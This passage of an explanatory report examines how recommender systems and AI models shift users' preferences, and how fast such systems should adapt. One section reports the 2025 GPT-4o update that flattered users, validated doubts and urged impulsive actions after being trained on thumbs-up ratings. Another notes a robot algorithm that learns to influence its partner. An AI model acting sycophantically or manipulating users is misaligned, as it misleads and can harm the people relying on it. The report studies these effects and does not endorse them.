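A person who was mildly in favor can therefore end up mildly against, even though the platform would have earned more clicks by showing articles in favor. Once her opinion is −0.30, articles against get more clicks, so the recommender will probably keep showing them, as in the comedy example. This can't happen to someone with strong enough views. If α were 0.2 and γ were 0.1, anyone whose original opinion was above 0.45 or below −0.45 would be expected to stay on the same side.

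More exploration reduces the effect on opinions but also reduces clicks. In the "in favor" case, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the shift caused by personalization from 0.45 to 0.25. The gain in clicks over random articles falls from 27 percentage points to 10.

The relative speeds also differ from those in the first model. With β = 0.7, the user covers 90% of the distance to a new resting point in about seven articles, however long she has used the service. The recommender's click averages respond more and more slowly, so R keeps growing. But the recommender's suggestions still change at once when one side's average overtakes the other's.

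### When people turn against what they dislike

Both models assume that people move toward whatever they see. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation, in which people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike:

new taste ∝ old taste + η × (liking for the item) × item

After each step, the model rescales the taste vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. The user's liking for an item is the dot product of the taste and item vectors, and η sets the user's sensitivity.

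If the platform shows the same item every time, liking grows toward 1 if it starts above zero and falls toward −1 if it starts below. Suppose η is 0.1 and a user barely likes a song, at 0.1. Her liking reaches 0.74 after 25 plays and more than 0.99 after 50. If her liking starts at −0.1 instead, it falls to −0.74 after 25 plays and below −0.99 after 50.

The platform therefore needs to know almost nothing about her. It can repeatedly play any song she likes slightly, and she loses at most a fixed total amount of enjoyment compared with ideal suggestions. Choosing the best match at the start reduces this loss only by a constant factor. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that a platform understands its users.

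Dean and Morgenstern also ask how a platform could avoid changing a user's taste. A random mix of items can work better than always showing the closest available item, which gradually draws her taste to that item. If two songs lie 30 degrees from her taste on opposite sides, playing each half the time makes their sideways pulls cancel on average, so her taste stays near where it began. This requires a suitable range of items and a good estimate of her original taste, which the platform must make from ratings that change as it collects them. Her taste also settles only if her sensitivity, η, falls over time, because with a constant η each song keeps moving it a little.

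### What averages and snapshots miss

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) shows how comparing yearly surveys of a platform's users could fail as a check for preference drift. The paper applies the anchored law of Rossi and colleagues to a whole population and allows opinions and suggestions to take any value.

In the model's simplest case, the recommender gives each person one random suggestion and repeats it forever. Suppose the suggestions have the same bell-shaped distribution as the original opinions, and people have no anchor (α = 0). Each person ends up holding the opinion the recommender suggested to them. The distribution of opinions stays the same, so the surveys would show no change, even though the typical person has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

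An anchor makes the change easier to detect. If the original opinion keeps a third of the weight, the typical person still moves by 0.94 standard deviations, but the spread of opinions in the population shrinks by a quarter. This recommender never learns, which makes it an extreme example, but Lanzetti and colleagues also simulated recommenders that explored regularly and kept the best suggestion so far. When anchors were weak, the settings that moved individuals most were again those that changed the population least.

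Comparing different users at a single moment can mislead too. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates shoppers and music listeners using records from Amazon and Last.fm. For each choice, a simulated user picks from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The simulation retrains the recommender on these choices at regular intervals.

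At a fixed adoption rate, each simulated user's consumption became less varied over time, with every recommender tested and in both datasets. Comparing users only at the end of the simulation can suggest that recommenders broaden people's choices, because users with higher adoption rates could appear to have more varied consumption. But the adoption rate mainly affected how varied their consumption was at the start.

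This shows what the simulated users consumed, which is not necessarily what they wanted, because the model has no separate variable for taste. When users choose independently, 40% of their options are generally popular items and another 40% are items they have often chosen before. Some of the decline could come from this rule rather than from the recommender.

### When engagement counts for too much

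The recommenders so far pursue ratings or clicks without planning for their effect on users. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, consider one that does plan, knows everyone's opinions and maximizes a score over an unlimited future. For one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion and u the position of the suggestion, both measured from the user's original opinion, which is neutral. The score at each moment is

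E × x × u − P × x² − D × x² − X × u² − C × (u − x)²

The weight E rewards engagement, which is high when a suggestion agrees with a strong opinion. The other weights penalize extreme opinions (P), departures from the opinion the user would have held without the recommender (D), forceful suggestions (X) and suggestions far from the user's current opinion (C). The full model adds social influence, several topics and a penalty for showing very different content to connected users.

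The design is certain to be well behaved if

D + P + C > (E + 2C)² / (4 × (X + C))

If the four penalties all have a weight of 1, E must be below about 2.9. A user with an anchor of strength 1 is the clearest example of what can go wrong above this limit. Holding her opinion at x takes suggestions twice as extreme, so u = 2x, and the score becomes (2E − 7) × x². If E is above 3.5, the score grows with x, so the platform can always score higher by making her more extreme.

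Mariano and Frasca construct examples of other failures. In one, the best policy exists but leaves opinions unstable. In another, no policy achieves the best possible score, so the platform has no optimal policy to implement. A penalty that ignores some combination of opinions can also let that combination diverge. These examples show only that the failures are possible, and real opinions can't grow without limit. But they do show that adding a penalty for polarization is not sufficient, because the penalty must be large enough relative to the reward for engagement.

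### Which conclusions depend on the law

The effect of exploration depends heavily on how people react to what they see. Random suggestions make everyone's tastes alike under the first law, but can make them diverge under biased assimilation. Hązła and colleagues, cited by Dean and Morgenstern, proved that if everyone sees the same randomly chosen content, the population almost surely splits into two opposing camps. A platform that added random suggestions to reduce polarization could therefore increase it.

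| Assumed law | Effect of an item on taste | Lasting effect of the original taste | Effect of random suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction (Lankireddy and colleagues) | Always toward the item | None with much exploration; otherwise it helps select the final taste | Tastes converge |
| Attraction with an anchor (Rossi and colleagues) | Toward the item, with a pull back | Permanent | Opinions become milder but stay distinct |
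| Biased assimilation (Dean and Morgenstern) | Toward liked items, away from disliked ones | It determines which side the user ends up on | Shared content splits the population |

All three laws reinforce what the recommender already does. Boredom has the opposite effect, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar suggestions. In the comedy example, replacing tanh(2y) with −tanh(2y) represents boredom, because seeing more comedy then makes the user want less of it. The two strong tastes are no longer resting points, and she ends up liking comedy and news equally, whatever her original taste and the value of ρ. For ρ between 0.1 and 9.9, her taste swings from one side to the other before settling.

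In these models, a recommender can therefore lock in its own early mistake only if the law reinforces exposure and the recommender exploits what it has learned. For such a mistake to reverse someone's taste completely, the anchor must also be weak.

An experimenter could distinguish some of these laws by repeatedly showing people something they mildly dislike. Attraction predicts they will come to like it, while biased assimilation predicts they will dislike it more. With a strong anchor, any change should fade once exposure stops. The same person may also follow different laws for different things, liking an unfamiliar song more with each play but rejecting a political argument more strongly each time she hears it.

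## Has preference drift been measured in real users?

Experimenters have changed what people see on social media and recorded shifts in their opinions within days or weeks. But the longest experiment described here lasted six months, and most measured political attitudes, not tastes in music or video. Claims that preferences drift over years still rest mostly on model predictions.

### Three reasons a feed can change

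Suppose a woman's feed contains far more cooking videos in June than it did in January. The recommender may have detected an interest she already had, she may have changed what she clicks on, or she may have come to like cooking more. Her viewing record could look the same in all three cases.

Google's method for measuring attention to ads can rule out the first explanation. To apply it to video recommendations, researchers would show randomly chosen people extra cooking videos for several months, then have them and a control group choose from the same unpersonalized list.

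Separating tastes from behavior is harder. A habit of clicking on familiar thumbnails can carry over to the new list, so the experimenter should also ask people what they want to see, preferably away from the platform. Even then, their answers may reflect new information. Someone who sees more crime reports may rank crime higher as a political issue because she believes it is rising, although she wants the same things as before.

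The opposite approach holds the user fixed. A bot can replay a real person's viewing history and then follow a preset rule, so any later change in its recommendations comes from the system. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* describes such an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's sidebar recommendations became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage adjusted more slowly. Sidebar recommendations may therefore stop reflecting an interest long before a person loses it. The bots also watched less partisan content on average than the corresponding real users, which suggests that users' own choices explain part of what they watch.

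### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and controlled its recommendations. In three experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the rest, the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides. A fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences, some of which became more extreme. The researchers recruited 8,883 people across the four experiments, and the average viewing time was about 23 minutes.

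The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people who had balanced recommendations, the share of liberal videos was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. Random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so people's choices could have changed without any change in their tastes.

Attitudes hardly changed. Liu and colleagues combined answers to several policy questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted recommendations shifted this score significantly in only two groups, both in the third experiment. The shift was 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, the increasingly extreme sequences had no more effect than the constant ones.

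These null results are informative because the first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of opening video also changed moderates' attitudes in some comparisons, so the survey could detect persuasion.

Shifts too small to detect in one session could still add up. If each session moved the score by 0.002 and the effect never faded, 50 sessions would move it by 0.1. If people lost a tenth of the accumulated shift between sessions, the total would never exceed 0.02. An experiment with one session can't distinguish these cases.

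### Reranking posts for a week or for six months

Attitudes moved more clearly when experimenters targeted hostile posts. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025) reports experiments on 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X (formerly Twitter). A language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party or support for partisan violence. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved these posts down some people's feeds for a week and inserted more of them into other people's. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

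The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 scale than their control group did. People who had seen more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder than their own control group did. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees warmer and 0.17 to 4.79 degrees colder.

Surveys inside the feed also found changes of about 4 to 5 points out of 100 in anger and sadness. The survey after the experiment found none, so Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were short-lived. The two kinds of survey are hard to compare because one asked about the present moment and the other about the previous week. Nobody checked whether the warmer or colder feelings toward the other party lasted beyond the first day.

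In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US presidential election. For up to six months, a browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, the rankings reduced an index of partisan hostility by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence.

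Months of reranking had no larger effect than a week of it, so there is no sign that the effect keeps growing. The comparison is rough because the two experiments changed feeds in different ways and the longer one couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

Stray and colleagues suspect that they measured the settled effect, because users generally adjust to platform changes over about three months. That estimate comes from industry experience with algorithm changes, and feelings about a political party may shift more slowly. The last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so it can't show whether the effect lasted after they ended.

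### Turning an algorithm on and off

If a feed slowly changes what people want, they should also be slow to change back once the feed returns to normal. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to about seven weeks of either its algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Some had previously used the algorithmic feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

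| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

The effects are measured in standard deviations. People who switched to the algorithm were, for example, 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

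Slow recovery could explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect on opinions, but if seven weeks were enough for opinions to shift, recovery at the same speed should also have been visible. The switch-off test included about three times as many people, so it should have been better at detecting a change of the same size.

Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation. The algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, some people followed them, and a chronological feed continues to show posts from followed accounts. To check this, the researchers recorded the contents of participants' chronological feeds, even for people using the algorithmic feed. The algorithm's current choices cannot directly affect a chronological feed, which depends on whom a person follows. After people had used the algorithm for seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their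 chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the control group's. Only 599 people, including those who had started with the algorithm, ran the recording software at the end, so this estimate is less certain than the survey results.

The lasting change may therefore be in which accounts people follow rather than in what they want. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly reduce the share of conservative content in their feeds, so there was little to move their opinions back.

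The two switches also involved different people. Those who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in ways the survey missed, such as a stronger desire for control. A better test would turn the algorithm on for one group, then turn it off for the whole group and restore the original list of followed accounts for half of them. If opinions stayed shifted in that half, the lasting change would be in the people themselves.

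The evidence also includes null results on partisanship. The University of St.Gallen suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts, but they may also be insensitive to feeds. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. That study tested only turning the algorithm off, so it could have missed a lasting effect of earlier exposure.

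### Why a small test can mislead

Companies usually evaluate a new recommender with an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. If the test ends before users have adapted, it measures only their first reaction. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a further problem. The new model usually learns from data that the old model has shaped, because the old model still serves most users. They define the resulting error as

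bias = effect measured in the test − effect of a full launch

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people watch 62 minutes a day with the old recommender. With a new one that favors lesser-known cooks, they watch 60 minutes if none of its training data come from its own suggestions and 65 minutes if all of them do, rising linearly in between. In a test on 5% of users, with both recommenders trained on the same shared data, those users watch 60.25 minutes, so the new recommender seems 1.75 minutes worse. After a full launch it would be 3 minutes better, so the test's estimate is biased by −4.75 minutes.

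If the company repeated the test on half its users, the new version would appear better by 0.5 minutes. The company would see the result change from a loss to a gain and could infer that it depends on how many users have the new version.

Content creators may also need time to adapt. In one case Zheng and Zhao describe, a new thumbnail format had no significant effect in tests before launch but a positive effect afterward, perhaps because creators had redesigned their thumbnails to suit it. Zheng and Zhao give no figures for this case, and other changes around the launch may have contributed.

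Training each version only on data from its own users would remove part of the bias. But creators would still cater mainly to the old recommender, and users would still arrive with tastes formed under it.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

This bias usually favors the old version, but a short test can also favor a new version that serves people badly over time. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

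In this update, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Willison quotes an OpenAI statement that each change had looked beneficial individually. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

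*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched a version of GPT-4o because its A/B tests were favorable, although some testers had said the model seemed slightly off. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up shows that an answer pleased someone at the time, but not whether the person would be glad of the advice a month later.

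The episode is evidence that a system can drift toward what users reward, but not that the users' preferences changed. Three days is very little time for a slow change in what people want, and many users complained about the flattery almost at once.

Longer tests would have been difficult at the pace of OpenAI's releases. Willison notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier. If users need three months to adjust to an update, OpenAI would often release the next one before a test could measure the effect on users who had adjusted.

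### Learning a bias from an AI

In a series of experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot found that repeatedly interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgments more biased (*How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, *Nature Human Behaviour*, February 2025). The effect was larger than when people interacted with each other, partly because AI systems tend to amplify the biases they pick up. Participants often didn't realize how much the AI was influencing them.

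The Debrief reports that people were less easily influenced when the researchers told them the judgments came from another person. The researchers think people expect an AI to be more accurate than a person. This influence can harm people's judgments, but working with an accurate AI could improve them.

These experiments show that a feedback loop between people and a system can amplify small errors. But they measured people's judgments, not their preferences. Someone who adopts an AI's judgment because she thinks the AI is more accurate than she is may drop that judgment as soon as she learns it is wrong, whereas a change in taste doesn't depend on a belief about the AI.

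### How long must a study run?

The answer depends on how quickly people change, which is often what the study is trying to find out. If a change approaches its final level exponentially, the share of it that is visible after a time t is

share = 1 − 0.1^(t/T)

where T is the time people need to complete 90% of the change. The first three rows of the table use the approximate treatment lengths of the experiments on X and the six-month study.

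| Length of treatment | Visible share if T is 3 months | Visible share if T is 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 16% | 2% |
| 7 weeks | 71% | 14% |
| 6 months | 99% | 44% |
| 2 years | Almost 100% | 90% |

A study that measures only part of an effect needs more participants, because the number required is proportional to the inverse square of the measured effect. If T is three months, a one-week study needs about 38 times as many people as one that runs until the change is complete. If T is two years, it needs about 2,100 times as many.

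Even a completed change may be too small to detect easily. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each. If d is 0.03, close to the average effect that Stray and colleagues found, each group needs about 17,800 people. Asking the same questions before the treatment reduces this to about 3,400 if people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.9.

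Recruiting that many people and keeping them for years would be difficult. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, only a few months later. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that recruiting through social media ads cost $50 to $90 per person who installed the extension. Liu and colleagues think their samples were already near the limit for experiments that take so much of participants' time.

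To find out whether a change lasts, researchers would have to keep surveying people after the treatment ends. If a preference took two years to form and two years to fade, the study could take four years.

A platform could measure preference drift more easily than outside researchers could. It could keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on a fixed recommender for years and regularly ask them and other users the same questions. But both groups would see videos from the same creators, so the comparison would miss any change in taste that came from creators adapting to the main recommender.

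## How can designers set the speed of adaptation?

Designers can control how fast the system adapts, though not how fast people learn. They can limit how much each update changes, wait longer between updates, or let only part of the system learn quickly. They can also try to predict how people will adjust instead of waiting for them to do so.

### Limiting how much an update changes

The simplest limit is a test that each new version must pass before release. *Trinity* (2026) describes one for a recommender whose users behave erratically because they are new to the service. Its operators release a newly trained version only if it ranks items better than the current one and its predictions of total clicks are not noticeably less accurate. The test requires only click records, but it limits errors rather than the size of changes, so a version could pass and still behave very differently from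 the current one.

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring change directly by running two versions of a system on the same requests and counting how often the outcome differs, for example when one answers and the other declines. This count misses changes in the content of the answers.

In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) limit only an update's unintended changes, because a strict limit on total change would also block useful updates. Before training, the developer declares which requests the update should affect and publishes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the declaration. The operator then runs the old and new versions on real requests and counts the decisions that change outside the declared area. This requires a representative sample of user requests, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

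In tests on language models, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that ordinary narrow updates changed were inside the declared area. One medical update changed 9.9% of the decisions outside medicine, while accuracy on decisions outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points. The update would have passed an accuracy test, but anyone who had learned when to trust the old model would have had to relearn some of that.

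Training the new model to reproduce the old one's decisions on typical requests cut such changes by a factor of three to seven for several kinds of update. Usama and Qadir could then certify a 5% limit on them using between a few hundred and a few thousand requests. If no decision changed, their formula would require 158 requests for 95% confidence. A tester who fixed the number in advance would need only 59, but the longer test stays valid if the tester checks after every request and stops as soon as there is enough evidence.

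The method made one of two models lose part of a small medical gain. It also fails for open-ended chat, because processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses even when the model was unchanged.

Limiting how much each update changes a model's decisions doesn't limit the speed of adaptation unless the designer also limits the number of updates in a given period. A model updated every five hours, like Cursor's Composer, could go through 288 versions in 60 days. If each update changed 0.1% of decisions, up to 29% could change in that time. To keep the total below 5%, the designer would have to limit each update to about 0.017%.

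### Greedy and lazy deployment

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for releasing a model that learns from one example at a time. Greedy deployment releases the model after every example. Lazy deployment keeps training the model but releases it only after a batch of examples, and the batches grow over time. The batch before the kth release contains about k^α examples, where the designer chooses α.

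Both schedules reach the stable point if ε × β/γ < 1, the earlier condition on people's reactions. To bring the expected squared distance from that point down to e, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/e releases and 1/e examples. Lazy deployment needs about 1/e^(1/α) releases and 1/e^(1 + 1/α) examples. The table gives these numbers for e = 0.0001, ignoring constants.

| Schedule | Releases | Examples |
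|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, α = 1 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Lazy, α = 2 | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, α = 4 | 10 | 100,000 |

Strong reactions set a minimum number of releases, which limits the advantage of a high α. Even with unlimited data, each release may leave a fraction ε × β/γ of the remaining distance. If that fraction is 0.9, reducing the squared distance to a ten-thousandth of its starting value takes 44 releases.

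Strong reactions hurt greedy deployment more than lazy deployment. Greedy deployment's error bound is proportional to 1/((γ − εβ)² × k), so if β and γ are both 1, it needs about 100 times as many examples when ε rises from 0 to 0.9. In simulations of credit scoring, greedy deployment did better when reactions were very weak (ε = 0.001), but lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100, which is far beyond the range the theorems cover.

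To choose between them, a designer needs a rough idea of how strongly people react. The theory assumes that people react instantly, so designers can't use it to decide how long to wait. Lazy deployment updates the system infrequently, which gives people fewer versions to learn, but each release may be a big change. The traffic forecasts described earlier became unstable when the service waited too long between full refits. Moving the model only part of the way toward the new fit at each release reduces that risk.

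Some engineers choose the interval between updates by trial and error. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes software that predicts how quickly servers will respond. It updates after every 200 new measurements from a server, the smallest batch that avoided oscillation. Testing a single interval on people could take months.

### Fast and slow layers

A designer can let a personal profile change after every conversation while the shared model stays fixed for months. The profile adapts to one person's needs without changing the system for anyone else. The designer has to know which preferences differ between people and change quickly, since those belong in the profile.

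The layers still depend on each other. Suppose a shared model writes replies that average 200 words, and one user prefers 120. Her profile learns a correction of −80 words. If the next shared model averages 260 words, the old correction gives her replies of 180 words, and the profile has to learn a new one.

Companies face a similar problem when they update embeddings. According to *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025), a new version may be incompatible with the models that use the old one, and retraining them all can stretch the transition to months or even quarters. The paper proposes a matrix that converts new embeddings into close approximations of the old ones. In A/B tests, the converted embeddings did not worsen the platform's metrics, but the tests didn't measure whether users had less to relearn.

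The best evidence that layers can help people learn is indirect. The paralyzed person described earlier kept a skill when each day's decoder built on the previous one. But layers don't prevent steering, because the operator still controls the slow layer.

### Predicting how people will adjust

Izzo and colleagues avoid long waits with an algorithm called Stateful PerfGD, short for performative gradient descent. At each deployment, the operator records the model's settings and a summary of people's behavior before and after. Comparing recent deployments gives two estimates: A, how much behavior responds to a setting within one round, and B, how much of the previous behavior carries over. Then

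long-run response = A/(1 − B)

If raising a setting by 1 changes behavior by 0.2 in the first round, and 0.8 of any earlier change carries over to the next round, behavior will eventually change by 0.2/(1 − 0.8), or 1. The operator adjusts the setting in the direction that should reduce the long-run loss, then updates the estimates.

In one simulation, people needed 64 rounds to complete 99% of their reaction, but the algorithm came close to the best possible result within 50 deployments. In a simulated contest with spammers, the algorithm found the best filter in six deployments. Ordinary retraining settled at a stable point with a loss about 10% higher.

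With d settings and d measures of behavior, the operator needs records of at least 2d past deployments. It must also know the general form of the data, and people's behavior must eventually settle if the model stays fixed. The number of settings may be manageable if people respond only to something simple, such as a credit score. The guarantee is weak, because shrinking the error bound by a factor of ten takes about 100,000 times as many deployments. An operator that can predict people's long-run response can also steer them, and Izzo and colleagues warn that the method may push people toward behavior that is easy to classify but bad for them.

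In *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) assume that the designer already knows how users react. Their recommender, like the planning recommender described earlier, needs penalties that are large enough relative to the reward for engagement. The operator would also need to know everyone's opinions and who influences whom.

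A robot working with one person faces a harder problem, because the way that person adapts may change too. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) addresses this with an algorithm called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), which compresses each interaction into a short code for what the partner did. RILI uses the codes for the last four interactions to infer how the partner changes strategy, then predicts the next strategy. It uses reinforcement learning to choose actions that should bring high reward over many interactions, including by influencing the partner.

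Parekh and Losey tested RILI against an earlier method, LILI, which assumes that every partner follows the same rule. In a computer game of tag with 22 people and 15,000 interactions, RILI caught people 37% more often. It also influenced them to hide more often in the half of the circle it could reach sooner. In a second study, a robot arm tried to choose the same colored blocks as its partner. It trained on 10,000 interactions with simulated people, then had 30 interactions with each of 11 real people. RILI matched the choices of ten of the 11 people more often than LILI did.

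RILI works less well when partners change their rules more often. In a simulated version of tag, the partner's rule had a fixed chance of changing after each interaction. When that chance was 1% or 5%, RILI did almost as well as a player that could see where the partner was hiding. At 20%, the gap was larger, but RILI still did better than the other learning methods.

| Chance of a change per interaction | Average life of a rule | Chance that a rule lasts four interactions |
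|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 interactions | 96% |
| 5% | 20 interactions | 81% |
| 20% | 5 interactions | 41% |

RILI still depends on timescale separation because, although the partner can change strategy in every round, the rule behind those changes must last much longer than the four interactions that the robot uses to infer it. Learning also takes many interactions without practice on simulated people. In some simulations, RILI trained for 30,000 interactions, and when partners then adopted unfamiliar rules, it recovered over another 1,000.

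### Fixed versions, notice and staged release

Language model providers let some customers decide when their model changes. Since its 4.6 generation, Anthropic has tied each model name to one fixed snapshot and released any update under a new name. Google Cloud's *Model versions* also lists names that switch automatically to the latest stable Gemini model. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can choose between a general alias and a full model name.

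Providers eventually retire fixed versions of their models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models from its API, the interface through which other software uses them. Specialized variants get three months' notice, and previews may get as little as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

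Users of Claude Opus 4.5 are getting exactly 60 days' notice of its retirement, from November 23, 2026, to January 22, 2027. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that GPT-4o would leave the API on January 14, 2027, only three months later, and doesn't explain in its schedule why the period is so short. Sixty days is near the low end of estimates of how long it takes to form a habit, and the notice helps only people who start practicing with the replacement before the old model is gone.

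OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in stages. Most ChatGPT users lost it on February 13, 2026, but business and education customers could use it in customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers will have had it for 11 months longer than ordinary users. The schedule gave people who had built something on the model more time than people who were only attached to it.

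None of these documents gives evidence that notice or staging makes relearning easier. Keeping old models available takes computing capacity, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring them. Staying on a fixed version can also make changes less frequent but larger, because a customer who skips three releases has to adapt to all their changes at once.

Notice of an update is more useful if it explains what will change. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts can't tell why a new version answers the same question differently. Users can then take longer to learn when to trust the new version. Developers often don't update their documentation, and a comparison of overall accuracy is too broad to help a doctor with a particular patient. Designers could instead explain why the two versions gave different answers in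 specific cases.

### The case against slowing down

A slow system lags behind real changes in what people want. Suppose a preference moves by v a day and a daily update closes a fraction s of the gap between the system's estimate and the latest data. The estimate then trails the preference by v/s. A larger s reduces this lag but lets in more random error. With v = 0.02 and daily noise of variance 1, the average squared error is:

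| Share of the gap closed each day | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.00 | 0.01 | 4.01 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Large recommenders may have little room to slow down. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) cites industry studies in which a five-minute delay in model updates measurably reduced performance. That is a strong commercial argument for speed, but it concerns immediate performance, not the long-run effect on users.

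Slow updates also leave known faults in place for longer. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after three days. If it had given 60 days' notice, users would have received flattering and sometimes dangerous advice for two more months. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing urgent fixes separately, limiting what else they change, and holding other changes for the next scheduled release.

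### Estimating R and choosing an update

An operator can estimate R by changing the system once and watching people adjust. Suppose a writing assistant sets the length of its drafts to match how much text users keep. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Make one change and hold it.** Give a random group drafts that are 100 words longer, and stop the assistant from learning from that group. Each week, show the longer drafts to a new random sample of other users. As in Google's ad experiments, the difference between the long-exposed group and the newcomers shows what people have learned.

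2. **Find the users' timescale.** After one to four weeks, the first group keeps 12, 20.4, 26.3 and 30.4 more words than the newcomers. The weekly gains are 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1, each about 0.7 times the one before, so people close 30% of the remaining gap each week. The difference will level off at 12/0.3, or 40 words. Completing 90% of the adjustment takes log(0.1)/log(0.7), or about 6.5 weeks.

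3. **Find the system's timescale.** Feed a copy of the assistant data with a sudden shift in length and count the updates it needs to cover 90% of the shift. If it updates weekly and closes half the gap each time, it needs 3.3 weeks. R is 3.3/6.5, or about 0.5, so neither side can treat the other as fixed.

4. **Check the strength of the reaction.** Suppose newcomers keep 20 more words at once. People will eventually keep 20 + 40 = 60 more words for every 100 added, a response of b = 0.6. Because b is between 0 and 1, waiting for people to settle and then refitting will not cause overshoot. If b were negative, closing more than 1/(1 − b) of the gap at once would overshoot. If it were 1 or more, no change of schedule would make the loop settle.

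5. **Choose the size and interval together.** For a target R,

interval = R × users' timescale / number of updates needed to close 90% of the gap

For R = 5, the system's timescale must be about 32 weeks, which several combinations achieve. The last column shows how far the drafts would trail just before an update if the amount of text people keep rose by one word a week.

| Share of the gap closed per update | Updates needed | Interval | Lag |
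|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.9 | 10 days | 15 words |
| 25% | 8.0 | 4 weeks | 16 words |
| 50% | 3.3 | 10 weeks | 19 words |

Small, frequent updates suit settings like length, where people may hardly notice each step. Larger updates every ten weeks are better if any change forces people to relearn something, because most people will have settled before the next one. The assistant would trail by only two words at its current speed, so the operator must decide whether the separation is worth a lag of 15 words or more.

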